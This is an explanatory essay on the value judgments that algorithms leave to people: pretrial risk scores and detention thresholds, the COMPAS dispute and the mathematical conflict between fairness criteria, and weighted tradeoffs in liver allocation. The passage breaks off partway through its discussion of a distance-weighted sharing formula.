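# Human discretion in value tradeoffs that algorithms cannot settle

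## What does an algorithm leave for people to decide?

Public bodies in many countries use algorithms to help make decisions about individuals, such as who receives a benefit, whose tax return is checked more closely, and which family a social worker visits first. An algorithm here is a fixed procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a score, a ranking or a decision. Some are short point systems that a clerk could calculate on paper, and others are large statistical models. The data do not determine what any of these procedures is for, how much of one good to give up for another, or which results are unacceptable even when the computer has made no mistake. Somebody has to make those choices. The debate over human discretion is about who should make them, and whether people do so well enough to justify leaving the choices to them.

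Pretrial release illustrates the problem. In the United States, a person who is arrested soon comes before a judge, who can release them on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins or an electronic tag, or keep them in jail until trial. The law still presumes the accused innocent, so detention cannot serve as punishment. Its purpose is to ensure that the person returns to court and commits no crime in the meantime.

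Many of these judges now have a risk score in front of them. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) puts the number of American defendants assessed by risk-scoring tools at over a million a year. One of the best-known tools is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted statewide. *About the Public Safety Assessment*, by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that helps courts use the tool, explains how it works. The PSA uses a published point system to combine nine factors drawn from the defendant's age, current charge, criminal history and record of attending court. It estimates the likelihood of three events before trial: a missed court date, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent crime. The PSA does not recommend release or detention. The judge makes that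 decision, and may also know about the strength of the evidence, the defendant's job and family, and both lawyers' arguments.

### What the score cannot contain

Suppose a tool of this kind correctly puts a defendant's chance of committing an assault before trial at 20 percent. In *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, Stevenson and Mayson (2022) calculate that a court that jails five such people can expect to prevent one assault. The other four would have assaulted nobody, and no one can tell in advance which four they are. Pollanen calls the number of people jailed to prevent one assault the "number needed to detain". It is one divided by the share of flagged people who would have gone on to offend, so it is five at 20 percent and twenty at 5 percent.

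The score provides no basis for deciding whether preventing one assault justifies detaining five people. Better data might show that the true risk was 12 percent or 31 percent, which would change the number of detentions per assault but not the number that is acceptable. American constitutional doctrine allows detention when the government's interest in safety "outweighs" the individual's interest in liberty, but, as Stevenson and Mayson point out, it includes no method for balancing the two. The court faces a *normative choice*, meaning a choice about what ought to matter, or how much, which facts and predictions alone do not settle.

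Mayson's *Dangerous Defendants* (2018) describes a hypothetical state that runs a risk tool on everyone who visits the driving licence office and proposes to briefly jail every visitor with at least a 16 percent chance of arrest in the next six months. Most people would object, although courts hold defendants on risks of about that size. Mayson argues that there is no clear basis for treating the two groups differently. Someone else may think that a criminal charge changes what the state may do to a person. They can agree that the risk is 16 percent in both groups and still disagree about whether the state may treat them differently.

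One could reply that the acceptable tradeoff between detention and crime can be measured too. Stevenson and Mayson try to measure it by asking people whether they would rather spend a given time in jail or be the victim of a given crime. This turns a vague balancing test into numbers, but a court or legislature would still have to decide whether survey answers should set the ratio, and whether harms to the detainee and to the victim should count on the same scale. These value judgments are probably easier to debate than the original balancing test, which is a real gain.

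### Three points at which people choose

People make normative choices at three points when an algorithm uses a defendant's record to inform a decision about jail. They choose a goal and an outcome to predict, a rule that turns predictions into decisions, and what to do about the particular person in the courtroom.

People must choose a goal before an algorithm can compute anything. Designers give an optimising system an *objective function*, the single quantity it should make as large or as small as possible. For a risk tool, this is usually a measure of error in predicting an outcome that the developers have chosen. A statistical method then finds the factors and weights that predict that outcome best. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, contrast this with older ways of making policy, in which a committee argued about which considerations should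 count and how heavily. With a predictive tool, people are left to argue largely about which outcome to predict. If a county also wants to keep defendants in work, developers have to include that aim in the outcome, or it will remain mostly outside the model.

Developers must also choose which outcome to predict. Courts want to prevent crime, but nobody has a record of all crimes, so developers use arrests instead. Many crimes never lead to an arrest, and the police choose whom to arrest, so a model of arrests partly predicts what the police will do. Developers must then decide which arrests to count. Wykstra's *What is "Fair"?* (2018) notes that many tools predict rearrest for any offence, including low-level and drug offences, even where the public is worried about violence. Pollanen gives a base rate (the share of a group for whom the predicted outcome actually occurs) of 20 to 30 percent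 for any rearrest before trial, against 2 to 5 percent for violent rearrest in most places.

A prediction does nothing until someone attaches a rule to it. The simplest rule is a threshold, and a little algebra shows what goes into one. Let *p* be the probability that a defendant will commit a crime if released, *h* the harm of that crime, and *d* the harm that a spell in jail does to the person detained. If jail is certain to prevent the crime, detention avoids an expected harm of *p* × *h* and inflicts a harm of *d*. It does more good than harm only when

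*p* > *d* / *h*.

If the crime is five times as bad as the detention, the threshold is 20 percent. If it is twenty times as bad, the threshold falls to 5 percent, and if it is only twice as bad, the threshold rises to 50 percent. People have to choose this ratio, because the tool supplies only *p*. They also have to decide which harms to count. Someone who counts only needless detentions, because a person who would have offended has no complaint, will compare *p* × *h* with (1 − *p*) × *d* instead. With the same five-to-one ratio, the threshold then drops to about 17 percent. Stevenson and Mayson reject that discount, arguing that American law forbids punishment before trial and so requires the court to count the detainee's suffering in full. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, treats all thresholds as value-laden for this reason, and adds that some people will object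 to the method itself because it treats the violation of a right as one more harm to add up.

Mayson thinks a court cannot avoid choosing a threshold by leaving it unstated, because any tool that sorts people has a cut point for "high risk," whether explicit or implicit. No statistical fact determines which probabilities count as high. The examples in *Dangerous Defendants* show how much the label can obscure. On the federal pretrial instrument, the top risk bracket meant a 10 percent chance of rearrest for any crime before trial. "High risk" on a Florida instrument meant 16 percent within six months, and on the PSA's scale for violence it meant roughly 8 percent for a violent charge within six months.

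Local people make many of the rules for using the PSA. APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* tells each jurisdiction to assemble a team of judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers, police, jail staff and others to fill in a grid. One axis is the score for missed court dates, the other is the score for new arrests, and the team writes a level of supervision in each box. The grid covers only people whom the judge has already decided to release, because federal and state law determine who is eligible for detention. Legislatures can divide this work differently. *The Institutional Life of Algorithmic Risk Assessment* (Solow-Niederman, Choi and Van den Broeck, 2019) examines how a Californian framework splits authority between central and local bodies, where the setting of thresholds is one of the contested matters. The choice of threshold also affects how mistakes fall on different groups,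 and reasonable standards of fairness conflict over how they should fall.

People still have to judge individual cases. A person with no criminal record who faces a charge of first-degree violence will score very low on the PSA, and a literal reading of the grid would release that person with hardly any supervision. A judge who thinks this is wrong may impose more. This is an *override*, which means a person's decision to replace a system's output in a particular case. The US Bureau of Justice Assistance expects some overrides wherever a court uses such a grid, since neither the score nor the charge captures every relevant fact, but it treats a high rate as a sign that practitioners do not accept the framework. APPR advises jurisdictions to limit the kinds of situations that justify an override, in case the exceptions overshadow the rule.

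How much an override can do depends on the person's role in the process. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare a gate with a switch. A judge who must sign every order is a gate, because no order takes effect without the signature. An official who watches a system and may step in is a switch, because the system issues decisions by default, even when the official is busy or asleep.

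### Weak and strong discretion

*Discretion* is the authority to decide among options that the governing rules leave open, or to depart from a rule. In *The Model of Rules*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1967) distinguishes weak and strong senses of the word. In one of Dworkin's examples, a sergeant ordered to choose the five most experienced men for a patrol has discretion in a weak sense. The order sets a standard, experience, but applying it takes judgment because there is no formula for comparing two years of fighting with ten years in barracks. If the order is simply to pick five men, the sergeant has discretion in a strong sense, because the order sets no standard for choosing them. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare list another weak sense, in which an official's decision is final, as when a baseball umpire's call stands whether or not the runner was safe.

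Other people can still criticise a sergeant who has strong discretion for choosing stupidly or out of spite, but not for disobeying.

A judge who has to decide whether a defendant is "dangerous" under a statute has weak discretion, because the statute contains a standard and a higher court can find that the judge misapplied it. The people who decide how many detentions one prevented assault is worth have something closer to strong discretion. Stevenson and Mayson derive two constraints on that choice from existing law: detention must avert more harm than it inflicts, and the harm to the detainee counts in full. Within those limits the ratio is open. Dworkin might well have disputed this description, since he argued that legal principles continue to bind judges after the rules run out, so that a hard case may have a right answer which only judgment can find. The difference matters for the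 design of a system because officials' accuracy can be assessed only where a standard exists. Without one, the question becomes who has the standing to choose.

For the same reason, an argument for discretion at one of the three points need not support it at the others. Someone may hold that only an elected legislature should decide how much liberty to give up for safety, and may oppose overrides because they let each judge make that tradeoff individually. Another person may accept a fixed threshold and still want judges to depart from it when they know something that the score leaves out. That argument depends on missing information and would no longer apply if the tool had it. Likewise, proof that judges override badly would not justify letting statisticians choose which outcome to predict.

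### Where discretion goes when the official leaves

A government that distrusts its officials may try to remove them from the last point. The history of Dutch student grants in Bovens and Zouridis's *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002) suggests what happens to their discretion. In the early decades of the scheme, officials knew many of the students and decided almost everything about a grant. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and they might award a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and concluded that anyone with a car could afford an education.

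By the mid-1960s the department had begun to mechanise. The first computers mostly stored files and printed decisions, but the department had to standardise each step it automated, and officials' room for judgment shrank over time. In what Bovens and Zouridis call a system-level bureaucracy, street-level officials are gone, and the key figures are system analysts and software designers. They decide what counts as income, or how to treat a case that the statute does not mention. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that when a policy is too vague to program, programmers may settle its meaning themselves and so take over authority that belongs to policymakers.

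The same would happen in the pretrial court if a county abolished overrides and let the threshold alone decide. Judges would lose their discretion over each defendant, and those who chose the outcome, the factors and the threshold would gain discretion, because nobody downstream could soften the result. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) describes this as an asymmetry, since the only way to relax a rule inside a system is to redesign the system. A harsh threshold affects everyone the system scores, not just the people in one harsh judge's courtroom. But it is also a single decision, which critics can find and contest if the county publishes it. *AI and the Transformation of Accountability and Discretion in Urban Governance* (2025) warns that discretion often moves to places where fewer people can see it. Green, in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments*,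 goes further and argues that risk tools do not deliver objectivity at all, because using them creates many new sites of discretion. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, find the same latitude in the training of language models, where annotators judge which of two answers is better, often with little instruction on how to rank conflicting principles.

Some people hold that the central choices cannot be computed, because they concern what matters and how much. The statistician Richard Berk and coauthors, whom Wykstra quotes, call the tradeoffs in criminal justice algorithms "matters of values and law" and leave them to stakeholders rather than scientists. Others reply that everything can be weighed, and that officials who refuse to state their weights are using some anyway. Still others distrust the officials more than the arithmetic, and argue that discretion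 mostly adds bias and inconsistency. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan recall that bureaucratic rules arose partly as a defence against arbitrary and inconsistent decision-makers. The clerk who docked a girl's grant because she could sew is an example of the conduct those rules were meant to prevent. Only evidence about judges and caseworkers can test whether discretion mostly does harm. The first and last of these views are compatible, since it may be true both that no calculation can settle how many detentions one prevented assault is worth and that a tired judge with forty cases to hear is a poor person to decide.

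## Why can no algorithm meet every reasonable standard of fairness?

People who agree on a threshold for detention may still disagree about whether its mistakes are distributed fairly across groups. Researchers have tried to make this disagreement precise by defining *fairness criteria*, which are exact tests of whether a system treats groups or individuals fairly. One example is equal error rates for Black and white defendants. Many criteria exist, and most have a sensible rationale. In 2016, a dispute over an American risk tool showed that the same scores could pass one criterion and badly fail another.

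### The COMPAS dispute

The tool was COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It produces risk scores from 1 to 10 using a questionnaire that covers matters such as prior arrests, employment, housing and drug use but does not ask about race. In May 2016 the investigative news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants, and set out its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and searched court and jail records to see who was arrested again within two years. Below, "reoffend" is shorthand for being arrested again within two years, and "harmless" for not being arrested again in that time.

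ProPublica treated any medium or high COMPAS score as a flag. By that measure, COMPAS flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend and 23 percent of the white defendants who did not. It also rated 48 percent of the white defendants who reoffended as low risk, compared with 28 percent of the Black defendants who reoffended.

Northpointe replied that the reporters had used the wrong test. In ProPublica's own tables, 63 percent of the Black defendants and 59 percent of the white defendants whom COMPAS flagged reoffended, so a flag indicated about the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. A later reanalysis, *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), found that a mistake in assembling the data had inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 percent to 45.1 percent. Correcting the mistake changes the share of flagged people who reoffend but barely changes the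 error rates, so the racial gap that ProPublica reported remains.

### The arithmetic of the conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the unequal error rates were a consequence of the very property that Northpointe was defending. Four quantities describe how well a yes-or-no flag works in a group:

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
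- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless people whom the tool flags.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

Suppose that the group has *N* members. Then *pN* of them reoffend, and the tool catches *pN* × (1 − FNR) of those. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the tool flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV harmless people. Dividing by the number of harmless people in the group, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

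FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

This equation follows from the definitions of the rates, so it holds however the tool decides whom to flag. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The exception is a tool that never flags a harmless person, because its false positive rate is zero in every group.

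To see the size of the effect, suppose a tool has a PPV of 60 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 25% |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 250 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 300 | 150 |
| Reoffenders missed | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless people | 500 | 750 |
| Harmless people flagged | 200 | 100 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 13.3% |

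A flag is equally reliable in both groups, and the tool misses reoffenders equally often. Yet someone in group A who would not reoffend is three times as likely to be flagged as their counterpart in group B, because A's odds of reoffending (500 to 500) are three times B's (250 to 750). Greater accuracy does not change this ratio. If the share of flagged people who reoffend rose to 90 percent in both groups, and the share of reoffenders the tool misses fell to 10 percent, the false positive rates would drop to 10 percent in A and 3.3 percent in B, which is still a ratio of three to one.

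In Broward County the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants, and ProPublica's counts necessarily satisfy the formula. Chouldechova also showed that if flagged people receive a harsher penalty, the difference in average penalty between harmless people in the two groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. In the example, if every flagged person spends 30 days in jail and nobody else spends any, harmless people average 12 days in group A and 4 days in group B.

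The conflict arises even with graded scores, such as those COMPAS produces, before they are converted into a yes or a no. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved this in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, using three conditions for tools that assign each person a probability of reoffending. Calibration within groups requires that, of the people in each group with a score of 30 percent, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score. Balance for the negative class requires that people who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups. Balance for the positive class requires the same for people who do reoffend. A tool can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or if it predicts perfectly.

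The proof is short. Let *x* be the average score of harmless people and *y* the average score of reoffenders. The two balance conditions make *x* and *y* the same in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of its members who reoffend, so the average score across the whole group is *p*. Since harmless people make up a share 1 − *p* of the group,

(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, and therefore *x* = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*).

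Two groups with different base rates *p* can share the same *x* and *y* only if prediction is perfect, with *y* equal to 1 and *x* equal to 0. When the base rates are equal, the conflict disappears, because giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three conditions, though those scores would be useless for telling people apart.

### What it would cost to equalise the error rates

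Suppose the county wants to lower group A's false positive rate to group B's 13.3 percent while keeping the chance that a flagged person reoffends at 60 percent in both groups. The formula then puts group A's false negative rate at 80 percent. The tool would catch 100 of the 500 reoffenders instead of 300. The change would spare about 133 harmless people and miss 200 more reoffenders. The county could get the same result by removing two-thirds of group A's flags at random, which shows how much information the plan discards. Nor could the county raise group B's false positive rate to match group A's. Even if the tool caught every reoffender in group B, with a PPV of 60 percent it would flag only about 167 of the 750 harmless people, or 22 percent.

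Chouldechova calculated that in Broward County, if the positive predictive value for Black defendants were set at the white figure of 59 percent, lowering their false positive rate to the white level would raise their false negative rate from 28 percent to around 70 percent.

The county might prefer to give up equal predictive value and use a different cutoff for each group. Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray built an interactive article for MIT Technology Review that lets readers try this on a sample of the Broward data. One solution is to jail white defendants with scores of 7 or more and Black defendants with scores of 9 or more, which jails about 9 percent of harmless people in each group. But a white defendant with a score of 7 then goes to jail while a Black defendant with the same score goes home, although the score implies the same chance of a new arrest. Hao and Stray point out that separate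 thresholds by race may also conflict with the US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

The white defendant with a score of 7 has an understandable complaint. So does the harmless Black defendant under the single cutoff, because it sends harmless Black defendants to jail more than twice as often as harmless white defendants.

### What the theorems establish

When base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, somebody has to decide which fairness criterion to relax. Better engineering will not remove the need to decide, and more data will do so only if it makes prediction perfect. The decision is normative because measuring each option's drawbacks does not establish which drawbacks are worse.

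The theorem also applies to a judge who relies on experience alone, because the judge's decisions have a false positive rate and a positive predictive value linked by the same formula. In the survey *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, Raghavan (2024), a coauthor of the theorem, draws the same conclusion about systems that decide some cases and pass the rest to a person. Such a system can sometimes meet every criterion on the cases it keeps, for instance by keeping a set in which the two groups have equal base rates. But the theorem still applies to the whole process, including the person's decisions.

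The mathematics does not imply that a person must choose between fairness criteria case by case. Error rates are measured across many decisions, so a judge cannot equalise them in a single case. A legislature could choose a criterion once, write it into law and leave officials no discretion. The mathematics has no bearing on who should make that choice.

The theorems also don't establish whether all the criteria matter morally, and Kleinberg and colleagues say they are not recommending how to handle the conflict. Companies selling a tool may not show the same restraint. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) imagines a company telling a judge that it has mathematically proven its algorithm fair, when the algorithm meets only one of several incompatible definitions.

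The base rates in these calculations count arrests, not crimes. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes, so some of the people counted as harmless in the tables probably committed crimes and were not caught. If police catch offenders from one group more readily than from another, the measured gap in base rates may be larger or smaller than the real one. The conflict between the criteria may then be milder or more severe for actual offending than for arrests, and we cannot tell which from arrest data alone.

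### Does fairness require equal error rates?

The forced choice would be much less troubling if fairness required only one of the competing criteria. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden examines eleven criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for fairness. On this view, a calibrated tool with unequal error rates need not be unfair to anyone, and there may be no tradeoff to make.

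In Hedden's argument, each person receives a random coin, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and tosses it once. A predictor reads the label and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50 percent. Nobody could predict better with the information available, and the procedure favours no one. The people are divided between two rooms. In a version with simpler numbers than Hedden's, half the coins in the first room have a 90 percent chance of heads and half have a 10 percent chance, while in the second room the chances are 60 and 40 percent. About half the people in each room will toss heads, so the base rates are equal. But among those who toss tails, the predictor wrongly predicted heads for 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second. It is hard to see how this treats the people in the second room unfairly, since the only difference is that their coins are harder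 to predict. With Hedden's own numbers, the predictor violates ten of the eleven criteria and satisfies only calibration.

Error rates also depend on people who are far from the threshold, a problem that Raghavan's survey takes from work by Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel. In the earlier example, suppose the police start arresting an extra 500 people from group A who pose no danger, and the tool rates them all as low risk. Group A's false positive rate falls from 40 percent to 20 percent. By this measure the tool has become much fairer to group A, yet it treats the original 1,000 people exactly as before, and the police have needlessly arrested 500 more.

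In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) accept that the coin predictor is fair but deny that the lesson applies to defendants. Someone can learn a coin's chance of landing heads by tossing that coin many times, whereas a risk tool must estimate a defendant's probability from the records of similar people. Viganò and colleagues argue that this infringes a claim to be treated as an individual, though other considerations can outweigh that claim. When a practice infringes such a claim, fairness may impose extra conditions on how its errors are distributed. Their reply exposes a gap in Hedden's argument, since a criterion that is unnecessary for coins could still be necessary for courts. But few patients feel wronged when doctors make predictions from other patients' records, and the reply does not show that equal error rates are necessary for courts.

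Calibrated scores can also be unfair. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019) describes how someone can manipulate a score to ignore relevant information yet stay calibrated, and links this to redlining, the historical practice of refusing loans to whole neighbourhoods. A lender who gives every applicant the average default rate of their neighbourhood can have perfectly calibrated scores, but applicants with secure incomes in poor neighbourhoods will lose out because the lender chose to ignore their incomes. Hedden's thesis is consistent with this because it concerns what is necessary for fairness, not what is sufficient. He also allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, even though they are not unfair in themselves.

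The legal scholar Deborah Hellman, whose work Raghavan summarises, objects to calibration on different grounds. She argues that it concerns what a court should believe about a defendant, whereas fairness is about how the court acts. She looks instead at the balance between false positives and false negatives, since it suggests how a decision-maker weighs the two mistakes. In ProPublica's tables, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532, while for white defendants it wrongly flagged 349 and missed 461. This difference may reflect more caution about Black defendants, but it can also arise without anybody weighing the mistakes differently for each group. ProPublica applied the same cutoff to both, and groups with different spreads of risk can produce such a pattern under a single cutoff. Hellman treats the imbalance as a potential sign of unfairness, which seems about right.

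Some philosophers doubt that statistics of this sort can settle whether an algorithm is fair. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms and argues that they would still differ morally even if their statistics were alike. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) warns that intuitions formed on very simple cases, such as the example of coins in rooms, can mislead when people apply them to real systems.

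Hedden's argument weakens the claim that every departure from equal error rates is an injustice, but it is a moral argument. A county that adopts calibration because it finds Hedden persuasive is still making a moral choice, though one it can give reasons for, which is better than inheriting the vendor's default.

### How severe is the conflict in practice?

Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even to nearly satisfy all three of their conditions, a tool needs nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The conflict is less severe when the groups' base rates are closer. If group B's base rate were 45 percent instead of 25 percent, its false positive rate would be about 33 percent, compared with 40 percent in group A, a difference some counties might accept.

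Small concessions on one criterion can also bring large improvements on another. Chouldechova found that letting the positive predictive values differ slightly allows a wide range of error rates. In ProPublica's tables, COMPAS had a false positive rate of 32 percent and a false negative rate of 37 percent across all defendants. If Black and white defendants had both faced those rates, the gaps of about 20 points in each kind of error would have vanished. A flagged defendant would then have had a 67 percent chance of reoffending if Black and 56 percent if white, compared with the actual 63 and 59 percent, so the gap in predictive value would have grown from about 4 points to about 11. Whether different cutoffs could produce those exact error rates depends on how the scores are spread within each group. Someone who cares mainly about defendants who would not reoffend will think this tradeoff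 worthwhile, but someone who thinks a score must mean the same for everyone will not, and may add that it requires separate cutoffs by race.

Hsu, Nandy and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, automate the search for such compromises. Their method sorts scores into bins and moves some people from one bin to another, with probabilities that can differ by group. It looks for the smallest total movement that keeps the violation of each criterion within a set tolerance. The criteria are equal error rates, equal predictive value and demographic parity, which requires the same distribution of scores in each group. They report improvements across the criteria with little loss of predictive performance. They hope to spare practitioners the hard choice of a single criterion, but a practitioner still has to set a tolerance for each one, and accepting 3 points for one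 criterion and 10 for another expresses a view about which matters more. Two people with the same original score may also end up with different scores because of their group and a random draw, and the person with the worse score could fairly resent that. Other researchers identify the best available combinations of criteria, but somebody still has to choose among them.

Auditors may also misjudge how severe the conflict is. In the doctoral thesis *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) argues that the usual practice of comparing a single disparity figure with a fixed limit raises false alarms in small groups and misses real disparities in large ones. Dividing people by race, sex and age together makes the problem worse because each subgroup is smaller. Ferrara proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size and identify when a group is too small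 to support a conclusion. In Broward County, where ProPublica compared nearly 3,300 Black and white defendants who did not reoffend, chance cannot plausibly explain a gap of 21 points between false positive rates. In a small county with 30 such defendants in each group, the standard error of that gap would be about 12 points, and the same gap would not be statistically significant by conventional standards. The county could then put considerable effort into trading one fairness criterion against another to remove a disparity that did not exist.

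How serious the conflict is therefore varies from place to place. An official may reasonably ignore it where base rates are close or the consequences of a flag are mild. Neither condition holds in Broward, where the base rates are 12 points apart and a flag may lead to jail.

### Looking beyond the single decision

In *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, Green (2022) thinks the discussion of fairness starts too late, because it judges a decision in isolation from the conditions around it. Green calls this approach "formal algorithmic fairness". A college that assesses every applicant by the same grades and test scores is fair in this sense, but it will still reproduce the inequalities of the applicants' schools. Under Green's alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", reformers should reduce both the social disparities that feed into a decision and the harm it does to those it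 goes against.

Both parts correspond to terms in the algebra. Reducing disparities beforehand brings the base rates closer together, and when they are equal the conflict disappears. Reducing the harm afterwards shrinks the extra penalty in Chouldechova's formula. If a flag in the earlier example led to 3 days in jail instead of 30, the difference in average jail time between harmless people in the two groups would fall from 8 days to 0.8, without any change to the tool.

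A court could also use a flag to offer help, such as transport to the hearing or drug treatment. Raghavan notes that such predictions would still violate some fairness criterion, but that the violations may trouble us less when the aim is to support people. They would still do some harm, particularly if help were scarce. The important mistake would then be failing to flag someone who needed help, and according to ProPublica's figures, COMPAS failed to flag white reoffenders far more often than Black ones. Which group has the stronger complaint can therefore depend on how the tool is used.

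"Escape" therefore slightly overstates what Green offers. While base rates differ, the theorem still applies to every prediction. Equalising the conditions that produce the difference may take decades, and judges must decide cases in the meantime. Green's proposal also requires political decisions about which inequalities to remedy and who should pay, and he acknowledges that these questions are contested. But he does show that the severity of the dilemma depends partly on policy. Changing the penalty for a high score may be a county's most effective remedy, and a county that argues only about the cutoff overlooks it.

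The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning, has come to think that fairness is the wrong frame for much of this debate. In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2025) asks whether using COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity in it. Even with equal error rates, jailing people to prevent crimes they have not committed would be controversial, and defendants might still be unable to understand or challenge their scores.

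Vendors of automated hiring tools advertise that their products have passed bias audits, but as far as Narayanan knows, none has let outsiders test whether the products predict job performance. When journalists tested one video-based tool, digitally adding a bookshelf behind the candidate raised the score considerably. A tool like that might treat men and women identically and still be a bad way to decide who gets a job. Narayanan still regards unequal error rates as a meaningful warning sign, and he credits the fairness movement with forcing companies and public bodies to fix some discriminatory systems. He advises using fairness metrics as diagnostics, never as constraints that a system must satisfy.

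That advice guards against optimising one number and calling the result fair. The conflict remains, because when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect, at least one of the diagnostics will always indicate a problem. Raghavan points out that this rules out a universal set of minimum tests that every acceptable algorithm would pass. Someone still has to read the results and judge whether a given disparity calls for a different cutoff, a milder penalty or an end to using the tool. Narayanan thinks that disagreements about how much disparity to accept belong in democratic politics, where even a brilliant philosophical argument for one criterion will meet fierce resistance if the public finds it unpalatable.

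## What remains to be chosen once the best available options are known?

Disputes over fairness criteria may persist even when the consequences of each option are known. A public body that had simulated every policy open to it, and trusted the results, could discard the plainly inferior ones but would still have to choose among the rest. The allocation of donated livers in the United States comes fairly close to this, because researchers have detailed records of donors and patients and can simulate what would have happened under different rules.

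The rules have to cover how far a liver may travel. Sharing livers over longer distances makes a patient's chances depend less on where they live, but a long journey can damage the organ and costs money.

### Adding the goals up or listing the options

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes two ways for an optimising system to pursue several goals. Designers can give each goal a numerical weight for its importance and have the system find the option with the highest weighted sum. Alternatively, the system can find the *Pareto frontier*, the set of options for which doing better on one goal means doing worse on another. An option off the frontier is *dominated*, meaning some other option is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one.

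The table compares three invented policies for sharing livers. The regional gap is the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest regional chances of a transplant within a year. The last three columns add the deaths to the gap multiplied by a weight, *w*, and the policy with the lowest total ranks first.

| Policy | Deaths a year | Regional gap | Total if *w* = 2 | Total if *w* = 20 | Total if *w* = 50 |
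|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 10 | **1,020** | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| B | 1,020 | 6 | 1,032 | **1,140** | 1,320 |
| C | 1,100 | 4 | 1,108 | 1,180 | **1,300** |

Moving from A to B adds 20 deaths and narrows the gap by 4 points, or 5 deaths per point. Moving from B to C adds another 80 deaths and narrows the gap by 2 more points, or 40 deaths per point. Minimising deaths + *w* × gap therefore selects A when *w* is below 5, B when it is between 5 and 40, and C when it is above 40.

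The weight *w* is the number of extra deaths that whoever sets it would accept to narrow the regional gap by one point. Better records might show that C leads to 60 more deaths than B, or 110, but no data on livers can show whether that is too many. Someone has to supply *w* before a computer can minimise the sum. The computer can find the frontier without *w*, but that leaves three policies and no way to choose among them.

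The list is still useful. A fourth policy with 1,050 deaths and a gap of 8 would be worse than B on both counts, and people with quite different values could agree to drop it. They may not need to agree on *w* either. An official who would accept 8 deaths a point and one who would accept 35 would both choose B. An official who chooses B but refuses to weigh lives against points has still acted as if *w* lay between 5 and 40. Philosophers disagree about whether any value of *w* could be correct.

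Weighted sums can also miss a policy that no other policy dominates. For example, nothing would dominate a policy with 1,070 deaths and a gap of 5, but no weight would select it, because it beats B only when *w* is above 50 and beats C only when *w* is below 30. A committee that only varied the weight would never find it. Asking for the fewest deaths with a gap of at most 5 would find it, but somebody would have to choose that limit.

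Limits of this kind appeal to people who dislike reducing every value to a single measure. Lin (2025), in *A harm-threshold model for ethical organ allocation*, proposes giving livers to the patients who would gain the most, except when that means passing over someone at high risk of dying soon for a small or uncertain gain. This may well be a better rule than simply maximizing the total gain, but someone must still decide how high a risk and how small a gain will trigger the exception.

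### How American policymakers chose

The real frontier has many more than three points. Bertsimas, Papalexopoulos and colleagues, in *Balancing Efficiency and Fairness in Liver Distribution*, compared seven kinds of sharing scheme, each with adjustable settings. The simplest ranks most patients by

score = MELD − λ × distance,

where MELD is a standard measure of how urgently a patient needs a liver, and λ is the number of urgency points that a patient loses for each mile from the donor's hospital. If λ were 0.02, a patient 500 miles away would lose 10 points and rank level with a local patient whose MELD score was 10 points lower. With λ at zero, distance drops out and livers go to the most urgent patients anywhere in the country. Once someone has fixed λ, the computer can rank these patients without further judgment.

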